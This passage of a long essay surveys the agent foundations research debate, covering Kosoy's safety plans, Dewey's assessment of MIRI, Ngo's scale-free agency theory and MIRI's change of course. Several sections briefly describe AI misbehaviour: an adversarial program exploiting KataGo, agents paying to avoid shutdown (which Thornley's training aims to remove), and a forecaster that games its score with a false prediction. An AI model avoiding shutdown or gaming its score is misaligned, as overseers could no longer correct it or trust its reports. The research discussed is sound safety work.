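Shah said he would be surprised if theories of this kind ever came with error bounds narrow enough to be useful. The theorem about world models that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 does have an error bound, but it is wide relative to small probabilities. For the same agent and depth of goals that gave an error of at most 0.07 earlier, the bound on the error for a probability of one in a thousand is nearly five in a thousand. An engineer could learn very little from that about whether the agent had allowed for a rare accident.

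Manheim objected to the definition of precision behind this discussion. riceissa had defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. In a comment on the post, Manheim said that every extra level makes predictions worse, even if the theory at the bottom is perfect. People can move from quantum theory to Newton's less exact physics because they know how much accuracy they lose. He thought economists were often better off with the model of a rational agent than with more realistic psychology for the same reason. The model is wrong, but they can estimate roughly how wrong and use it to work out what happens in a whole market.

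The definition causes another problem for Shah's argument. If "imprecise" means "unable to support two levels", his first premise is true by definition, and the dispute is about whether theories of rationality are imprecise in that sense. Showing that the theories lack the exactness of physics doesn't settle that. Rice and Manheim nevertheless kept the definition in their paper. Manheim's own account is more useful to an engineer because it lets her ask how large a theory's error is before she builds on it.

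### What complexity theory does for programmers

Kosoy expects a theory of intelligence to help engineers without specifying exactly what to build. She thinks it should play the role in AI engineering that complexity theory plays in algorithm design. Complexity theorists study how much time and memory different problems require. Suppose a programmer learns that every method of solving some problem takes about 2ⁿ steps for n items. Thirty items will take about a billion steps, and sixty about a billion billion. She still has to work out what program to write, but she can stop looking for a fast method that always works and concentrate on small inputs or special cases. She can learn from other results whether using many processors at once will help, or whether she can at least check a proposed answer quickly.

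In a second comparison, Kosoy says that a theory of alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) should relate to AI safety as complexity theory relates to cryptography. Cryptographers often prove that anyone who broke a certain code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. Engineers then have to find a practical version of the code and make sure the proof's assumptions hold in the real system.

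Sometimes the assumptions behind a result don't hold in practice. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to do calculations with it. The mathematical problem was as hard as ever, but the usual analysis had assumed that an attacker saw only the messages. AIXI's formula has a similar gap, since it assumes that the world can affect the agent only through the agent's inputs.

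Kosoy's comparisons describe what a successful theory would be like, but they don't show that anyone can find one. Complexity theorists can prove that no fast method exists for certain problems because they agree on what counts as a method, whereas researchers who study agents don't yet agree on what counts as an agent.

### Plans A, B and C

In reply to riceissa, Kosoy ranked three possible results of theoretical safety work by the strength of the guarantee. Plan A requires a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm is aligned or, failing that, a solid body of theory and experiment, as in cryptography.

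In Plan B, the proof is about a different algorithm, which is too slow to use. Researchers then rely on experiments and informal arguments to show that a practical algorithm is just as well aligned. Her example of such a pair is Q-learning and deep Q-learning, two methods for training a program with rewards.

In Q-learning, the program keeps a table that estimates, for every action in every situation, the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the estimate for some move is 10. The program makes the move, receives a reward of 2, and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of 20. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the move now seems to be worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. Because a single experience may be unrepresentative, the program might change the estimate by only a tenth of the difference, from 10 to 11. In 1992 Christopher Watkins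 and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

No computer could store a table with an entry for every picture that might appear on a video-game screen. In deep Q-learning, which DeepMind applied to Atari games, a neural network calculates the numbers from the picture. Adjusting the network to improve one estimate also changes many others, so the proof no longer applies. DeepMind's program still learned to play many of the games very well.

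The simple algorithm has also helped people improve the practical one. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt described how ordinary Q-learning can overestimate the value of its best move, and proposed a remedy. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate will be too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate, which the program uses as the value of its best move, will average 0.5. In 2015 van Hasselt and two colleagues showed that deep Q-learning had the same fault, and that a version of the remedy improved its play.

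This example is encouraging for Plan B, but if an informal argument about a video game is wrong, people risk only a low score, and they could find the fault by watching the program play. With a powerful AI, its makers might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Plan C requires exact models of all the ways an AI could fail, together with informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them. Kosoy compares this with the theory of overfitting, which happens when a program learns accidental features of its data. A main concept in that theory is the VC dimension of a family of rules, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "say yes to every number above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number yes or no but can't say yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. If a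 family of rules can fit any labels on the available examples, finding a rule that fits is no evidence that the rule will work on new examples. Kosoy says this idea helps people reason more exactly about overfitting even when they can't calculate the VC dimension.

She wrote that a sane civilisation would not build a general AI before it could carry out Plan A. In our civilisation, people should use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

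Shah was more optimistic about these three plans than about HRAD, because they are about the AI that people will eventually build. Kosoy replied that HRAD was relevant to her own research. For example, an AI may have to translate what it learns from a user's point of view into its own, and she thought this would require a theory of what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### Dewey's estimate

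Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, had to decide how useful such work was in practice. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he published his doubts about HRAD, after he and others there had spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed arguments for it.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory accounts of how a machine should reason. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. If HRAD was going to apply to advanced systems, he expected some early results to apply to existing ones. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker argument for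 HRAD than MIRI's.

He also doubted that a correct description would necessarily be helpful. Someone might show that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction and still not know how the network works or when it will fail. The later experiments on language models support him here. Researchers have argued about how closely the models match Solomonoff's method, but the evidence that models often copy earlier examples came from looking at their wrong answers.

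Dewey also considered other researchers' opinions. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for the organisation. Some reviewers found parts of the work impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that academics can overlook good work by outsiders, and he believed that philosophers had overlooked MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance.

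He preferred an approach based on Christiano's ideas, in which an AI learns to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought there was about a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the other research. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD, since few other funders would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

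Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test, and that it had had little influence partly because it combined ideas AI researchers already used. He thought the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better showed how basic theory helps engineers choose the right tools. To explain why early choices matter, he gave the example of the C language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. That small decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

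This is a good example of a damaging early mistake, but it supports HRAD less than Soares wanted. Programmers discovered the damage by using C, and they could describe the alternative without a theory of ideal computers.

Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach seemed better than MIRI's mainly because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano agreed that it had received less criticism, but said he had made it concrete enough to criticise easily and that many of its problems would arise for MIRI too. For instance, Solomonoff induction and logical induction can be unreliable in much the same way as machine learning.

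Another reader thought Dewey was asking for too much when he looked for complete descriptions. Programs in which several processes share data are hard to write because the processes may interfere with each other or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state a requirement precisely, such as "any process that requests the file will eventually get it", and then check the design against it. This doesn't help them decide how the screen should look or how to save memory. HRAD might similarly help people check one part of an AI.

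A funder can also support research that will probably fail. In the discussion of *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Her view is a reason to fund some of that research, and Dewey had reached much the same conclusion, but it doesn't support the claim that HRAD should come first.

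### What people have built

Dewey suggested getting more evidence by asking whether HRAD could help people understand how programs like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has to judge positions it can't analyse completely, so in effect it reasons under logical uncertainty.

Researchers later found a serious failure in a program of this kind without needing a theory of logical uncertainty. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a second program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, which normally plays better than any human. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by exploiting its tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring.

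Solomonoff's theory provides the clearest recent case of practical influence. It led Bloem to train language models on random computation first, which reduced the amount of real text that one of them later needed. The method works, at least on a small scale, but the theory served only as inspiration for it, as AIXI had for the researchers Dewey spoke to.

In AI safety, the nearest case is Thornley's work on agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that has no preference between a shorter and a longer life has no reason to give anything up to avoid being switched off. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tried to train simple agents to have this kind of gap. Each agent moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay its shutdown. Its reward for the coins shrank each time it chose the same length of life again. The best policy was therefore to choose randomly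 between an early and a late shutdown, and to collect as many coins as possible either way. The agents learned roughly this policy.

Thornley followed this in 2025 with a proof that agents of this type, if they meet some further conditions, ignore how likely they are to live for different lengths of time when they decide what to do. So theory guided the design of a safety method by showing which axiom of the ideal agent a designer might drop. But a grid with a few coins is a very easy test, and it gives little evidence about whether the same training would work on a system that can write software and make long plans.

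Neither case depends on MIRI's best-known results. There is no well-known example of a developer applying logical induction or functional decision theory to build an AI system that people use, or to make one safer.

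## Who has changed their mind, and why?

In 2018 Richard Ngo criticised a view he called realism about rationality. In the autumn of 2025 he said in the discussion of *Agent foundations* that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years and that he now endorsed something very close to that view, though he would have to reread his own essay to know exactly how close. He changed his mind without waiting for engineers to find a use for the view. He also thought that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. In 2018 he had regarded the habit of reaching for examples from physics as a symptom of realism about rationality, which he then considered a mistake.

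When someone asked Ngo whether he had written down his reasons, he linked to two earlier pieces and called one the closest thing he had. Neither revisits the arguments of the 2018 essay, so his reasons have to be inferred from what he wrote and said along the way.

### A gradual change

Filan interviewed Ngo in 2022 for a podcast episode, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, said that nobody yet understood in detail how general intelligence works, but he hoped for a more precise theory. This was already less sceptical than the "default skepticism" of 2018. He pointed out that the industrial revolution hugely increased people's ability to harness energy, and began before anyone had an exact concept of energy. But he put more weight on the simpler observation that bigger and faster brains get better at a lot of things.

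Ngo also advised researchers to solve the safety problem for a single agent first, without relying on "messy multi-agent dynamics". He disagreed with people who had argued that a world with many AI systems would be easier to make safe than a world with one. He has since stopped following his own advice, and by 2025 he was describing a single agent as made up of many smaller ones.

The second piece he linked to seems to be *Defining alignment research* (2024). It distinguishes engineering, which aims to make things work, from science, which aims to understand how they work. He thought a core obstacle to making powerful AI safe was that nobody understood neural networks well enough. He expected the big breakthroughs to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, like a new theory in physics that makes precise predictions.

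Ngo compared machine learning with psychology in the 1950s. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape what animals do, and refused to speculate about what went on inside them. Noam Chomsky objected that a set of learned responses couldn't explain how people handle sentences they have never heard before. Ngo thinks that researchers will likewise need to describe an AI model's internal workings once the model behaves consistently across many tasks. He places agent foundations in the corner of his chart furthest from ordinary engineering, because it studies cognition and concentrates on the worst case.

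This explains why Ngo wants a simple theory, but it does much less to explain why he expects to find one. He mentions Darwin's work on barnacles and finches and early physicists' work on the stars, but those are cases in which a simple theory turned out to exist.

### Agents made of agents

The other piece, from 2025, is about a *scale-free* theory of agency, one whose principles are the same at every size. A craving, a person, a company and a country would all be agents in the same sense, and the large ones would consist of smaller ones. In 2026 Ngo concluded from this that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI safety, and vice versa. If he is right, it makes sense to look for exact laws in sociology, because they would be the same laws that govern a mind.

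*Hierarchical Agency* lists some conditions that a theory of this kind must meet. The whole must be the same type of thing as its parts. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this condition, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group as a member. The theory must also be rich enough to describe real situations, and it must represent what agents are trying to do.

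Ngo defines a subagent as a set of beliefs and goals within a larger agent that are reasonably consistent with one another. A subagent might cover only what someone thinks and wants about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or a whole ideology if it is looser. The smallest subagents have jobs narrow enough for the standard theory to describe. A subagent that picks up cups might assign a utility of 1 to lifting the cup within a second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. It is harder to explain what happens when such subagents combine.

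In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each want only cake for themselves, and each values every cake equally. They merge into one agent, which has 12 cakes to hand out. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if Alice, Bob and the merged agent all maximise expected utility, and the merged agent is indifferent whenever both of them are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If Alice's weight is larger, she gets all 12 cakes. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets what, and an extra crumb could lead it to give everything to Bob.

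Scott Garrabrant has studied rules that multiply instead of adding. Suppose the merged agent maximises the number of cakes Alice can expect times the number Bob can expect. An even split scores 6 × 6 = 36, and giving all 12 cakes to either person scores 12 × 0 = 0. Tossing a coin for all 12 also scores 36, because each person can expect 6. So the agent prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results. This violates the independence axiom, under which an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss between them. Garrabrant rejects the axiom, partly because he thinks the members of a group should be able to lock in a value such as fairness.

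Ngo's theory therefore drops independence, and with it the assumption that one utility function guides the whole agent. It also drops the assumption that an agent has a single set of beliefs from the start.

### Is the cake a good reason?

One reader thought the example failed even under its own assumptions. If Alice values every cake equally, she will accept slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none the rest of the time. She and Bob could therefore agree to give the cakes to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, and both could expect to gain. If each further cake matters less than the one before, adding utilities already produces a fair result. Suppose there are 12 cakes and each person's utility is the square root of the number they receive. An even split gives a total of 2.45 + 2.45 = 4.90, while giving everything to one person gives only 3.46.

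Another reader generalised the point, arguing that two agents who merge should want a deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. Any such deal turns them into a single expected-utility maximiser, though a coin toss may decide which maximiser they become.

Ngo agreed with the first reader's points and rewrote the passage. He still objects that these deals are fragile, because each side has a reason to lie about how hard its cakes are to supply, and whoever learns they will get nothing has a reason to back out. Supporters of expected utility regard such problems as messy details, but Ngo takes them as a hint that the theory leaves out something important.

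This argument is better than the original, but it supports a different conclusion. It shows that limited agents who can deceive each other may need rules that protect every member. The standard ideal could still be right for agents who can make a deal and keep it.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also approaches the theory from the opposite direction. He starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its senses, either by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world. When parts of the brain disagree, the usual model averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A part with its own goals could exploit this by exaggerating its confidence, so Ngo wants to replace the averages with arrangements that reward honesty.

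- **Beliefs** would come from a prediction market, as in logical induction. A part that notices an inconsistency can profit by trading it away.
- **Actions** would come from an auction, because a complicated plan works only if one part controls every step. Parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns. A part that expects a reward of 10 won't bid 12, since it would lose 2.
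- **Values** would come from a vote, because no later observation can show which values were right. The agent draws one ballot at random and follows it.

A random ballot encourages compromise. Suppose two equal factions each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 5 on average. If both switch to the third option, each gets 7. But, as Ngo acknowledges, each faction also has a reason to start from an extreme position so that the other has to concede more.

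Ngo hypothesises that the two approaches converge, in that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often end up with something like these markets, auctions and votes. He finds some support in work by Andrew Critch, who showed that agents with different beliefs should bet their influence on their disagreements, so that those who predict well gain power. But Ngo calls all of this vague and tentative, and says he is confused about how active inference chooses actions. Nobody has yet stated the conjecture exactly enough to prove it.

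One reader doubted that a simple scale-free theory could predict the things people care about. Natural selection or competition might explain how far ahead an agent plans and how widely it cooperates. A company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it in that time, and ants cooperate mostly within a colony because the colony survives or dies as a unit. But these pressures don't explain how millions of people can build a country and start a space programme.

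Ngo has a plan for connecting the theory with real systems. He first wants it to account for some known puzzles, such as the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10. In logic, any statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true if the agent takes the $5. An agent that reasons by proof can therefore convince itself that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and take the $5 for that reason. Ngo suggests having one subagent work out what follows from taking the $5 and another work out what follows from taking the $10. The theory would then have to cover how the two should reason about each other.

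Next, he wants to search neural networks for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts. As an illustration of what he hopes to find, the largest subagents might explain 80% of the variation in a model's choices, and the parts inside them 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. A sceptical reader expected current networks to be too messy to have such a neat structure. Another reader replied that if powerful agents really do tend towards it, there should be visible traces in today's models. Critics of agent foundations have asked for this sort of test, but it can't be run until the theory predicts a definite pattern.

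### How much has Ngo conceded?

Cole Wyeth, who ran the experiment on GPT-2 and Solomonoff induction, heard Ngo present these ideas at a conference and wrote an objection. He pointed out that a basic chess program has a clear goal and searches for the best move, yet contains no subagents. The AIXI approximation that learned Pacman doesn't need them either. Wyeth also described the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small animals so tightly joined that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. He thought the parts of any highly optimised agent would become similarly integrated and serve a single purpose. If they didn't, they might choose a leader at random and obey it.

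Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very wasteful. Whether he is right depends on how Alice and Bob value the cakes. If they value every cake equally, a random leader who takes all 12 leaves them no worse off on average than an even split. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, each can expect a utility of 1.73 from a random leader and 2.45 from an even split.

In his more important reply, Ngo said he expects agents like AIXI and coalitions of subagents to "converge in the limit of optimality". Short of that limit, he thinks an agent needs parts that think in different terms. One part may be unable to find a flaw in a clever plan, yet still warn that plans of that sort usually fail. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can ignore such warnings because it calculates so far ahead. Ngo thinks AIXI becomes relevant only when an agent can plan about the real world as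 precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he puts well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

So he has changed his mind about some parts of realism much more than others.

| Claim | Ngo in 2018–2020 | Ngo in 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has a simple theory | Doubted it | Accepts it and is trying to write one |
| Physics is a good model for sociology and ethics | Rejected it, at least for sociology | Accepts it |
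| Precise mathematics is the way to find the theory | Preferred vaguer theories and more cognitive science | Mostly extends mathematical frameworks, one of them from neuroscience |
| Intelligence is well defined in the limit | Doubted it | Suspects that agents with clear beliefs and goals are the limit |
| The limit is a good guide to the AI systems people worry about | Doubted it | Still doubts it |

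Ngo had once identified the last of these as the core of his disagreement with agent foundations. He can consistently believe in a simple theory and still doubt that claim, because the simple laws might concern how parts bargain and form new concepts, which the standard ideal agent doesn't do. He says nobody knows what it means for a realistic agent to act "approximately" like an agent with fixed beliefs and goals, because the latter, as people now describe it, can't learn new concepts.

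Ngo's writings leave at least two questions open. The first is whether there is a single best way for subagents to organise themselves. If there is, the idea of a perfect agent would return in a new form. Ngo asks what structure subagents would settle on and under which conditions, but he has no answer yet. The second question is what treating ethics like physics commits him to. He could mean that there are laws about how values form and combine, or that some moral claims are correct, and only the latter was on his original list.

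### Doubts about the Bayesian ideal

Wyeth has since moved part of the way towards Ngo's position. In an update to their exchange, he wrote that Bayesianism seemed less and less like a full account of intelligence, and that agent foundations might do better with a different starting point. He was still not convinced by coalitions. He credited this shift to conversations with Ngo and Demski, and to the doctoral thesis of Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher who questions whether Solomonoff induction is a suitable ideal.

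His main worry is about realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. In fact the tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. After each head, the agent thinks it 75% likely that the coin favours heads, and so gives the next toss a 62.5% chance of heads. That toss lands tails, which makes the two hypotheses equally likely again. The agent will repeat this mistake on every second toss, because neither hypothesis can describe the pattern.

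Solomonoff induction avoids this by including every computable hypothesis. But an agent that is part of the world can't contain a full model of it, and Wyeth came to doubt that such an agent could satisfy the assumption. *Agent foundations*, a wiki page with the same name as Altair's post, mentions infra-Bayesianism as a possible remedy. In this theory, which Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. It might specify that every second coin toss lands tails and leave the others open. The agent then prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

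Wyeth still endorses Bayesian methods where the agent can at least state a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. He has given up a particular foundation but is still looking for another.

The reader who argued in 2018 that better algorithms get more complicated said he had shared Kosoy's view until Ngo's essay turned him against it. Ngo later abandoned the view he had argued for in that essay.

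### Taking the agent apart

Demski never shared the strong form of realism, but in 2019 he began to question another assumption that many in the field shared. He used the term *partial agency* for systems that pursue a goal by some routes and ignore others that would work just as well.

Forecasting shows why anyone would want such a system. Suppose the chance that a bank collapses is 20% plus half the chance a forecaster announces, because her forecast frightens depositors. Suppose also that her penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and the result, counting a collapse as 1 and survival as 0. If she announces 40%, the chance is 40%, so her forecast is honest and her average penalty is 0.24. If she announces 0%, the chance falls to 20% and her average penalty falls to 0.20. A forecaster who used every available means to improve her score would therefore announce a figure she knew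 to be false.

People want a forecaster to fit her forecast to the world, without changing the world to make the forecast come true. A good forecaster therefore ignores one of the effects of her own actions, so she isn't a full agent as the standard theory understands it. Demski noticed that common ways of training machines often produce systems that ignore such effects too, for example when a program learns to predict each item of data as though its predictions had no influence on the next item. He came to think that full agency might need explaining as much as partial agency does.

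This work complicates the idea that capable systems all approach one ideal, but Demski didn't give up on theory. He had already begun the work when he wrote his defence of MIRI's research, and he treated partial agency as another thing to become less confused about.

### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI, which did more than any other organisation to start this research, has largely given it up. Its first technical agenda, from 2014, proposed working on problems such as decision theory and logical uncertainty well before anyone knew what methods would produce powerful AI. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, about systems that resemble existing machine learning. The next year it reported that its researchers now thought AGI before 2035 was more likely than they had previously believed, and that it would put more effort into new directions that involved writing software.

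Soares's November 2018 update, which explained deconfusion, also described these new directions. They included a search for new foundations for optimisation that would make AI easier to understand from the start. MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a reason to publish them. Ngo writes in *Defining alignment research* that MIRI's researchers thought work on agent foundations could help people build more capable AI, and that this motivated their secrecy. The agent foundations team carried on alongside the newer projects.

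At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. This was a judgement about one research programme, not a conclusion that intelligence has no laws. In January 2024 MIRI said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful systems. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year.

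MIRI's course since then is better evidence of how much time it thinks is left than of whether a theory of agents exists. Someone who thinks the theory exists but will take thirty years to find, and that powerful AI will arrive in five, has as much reason to stop as someone who thinks there is no theory. The slow progress is still some evidence that the theory is hard to find. In the ten years between the first agenda and the team's departure, nobody solved the problem of building a trustworthy successor, which Yudkowsky had hoped would be like the cannonball.

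Wei Dai left decision theory for a different reason. He feared that success might speed up dangerous AI. So researchers can change their plans because they doubt the theory, doubt there is enough time to find it, or worry about what people would do with it.

### Who does the work in 2026?

Altair has said that agent foundations is not yet a cohesive field, and its researchers are now spread across small groups and independent projects. Santiago Cifuentes extended the theorem about world models at Altair's own group, Dovetail. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) gives its mission as helping humanity through the creation of powerful AI "through foundational mathematics research". Kosoy is still looking for mathematical guarantees about learning algorithms, and Ngo is trying to develop his scale-free theory.

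Resolution, an organisation formerly called Sequent, is a newer arrival with much more money. It has been hiring academics who are new to AI safety, and it hopes to automate much of the research. By Ngo's account, it offered him a post in agent foundations in 2026, then withdrew the offer because of political opinions he had expressed publicly. He credits its leaders with taking seriously the idea that deep theories of intelligence remain to be discovered. But he worries that a machine able to do safety research would be just as able to make AI more powerful, and says he told them so before they withdrew the offer.

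His emphasis has changed on this subject too. In 2024 he was optimistic about automating the science of AI safety, because he expected the important discoveries to be simple enough for people to check.
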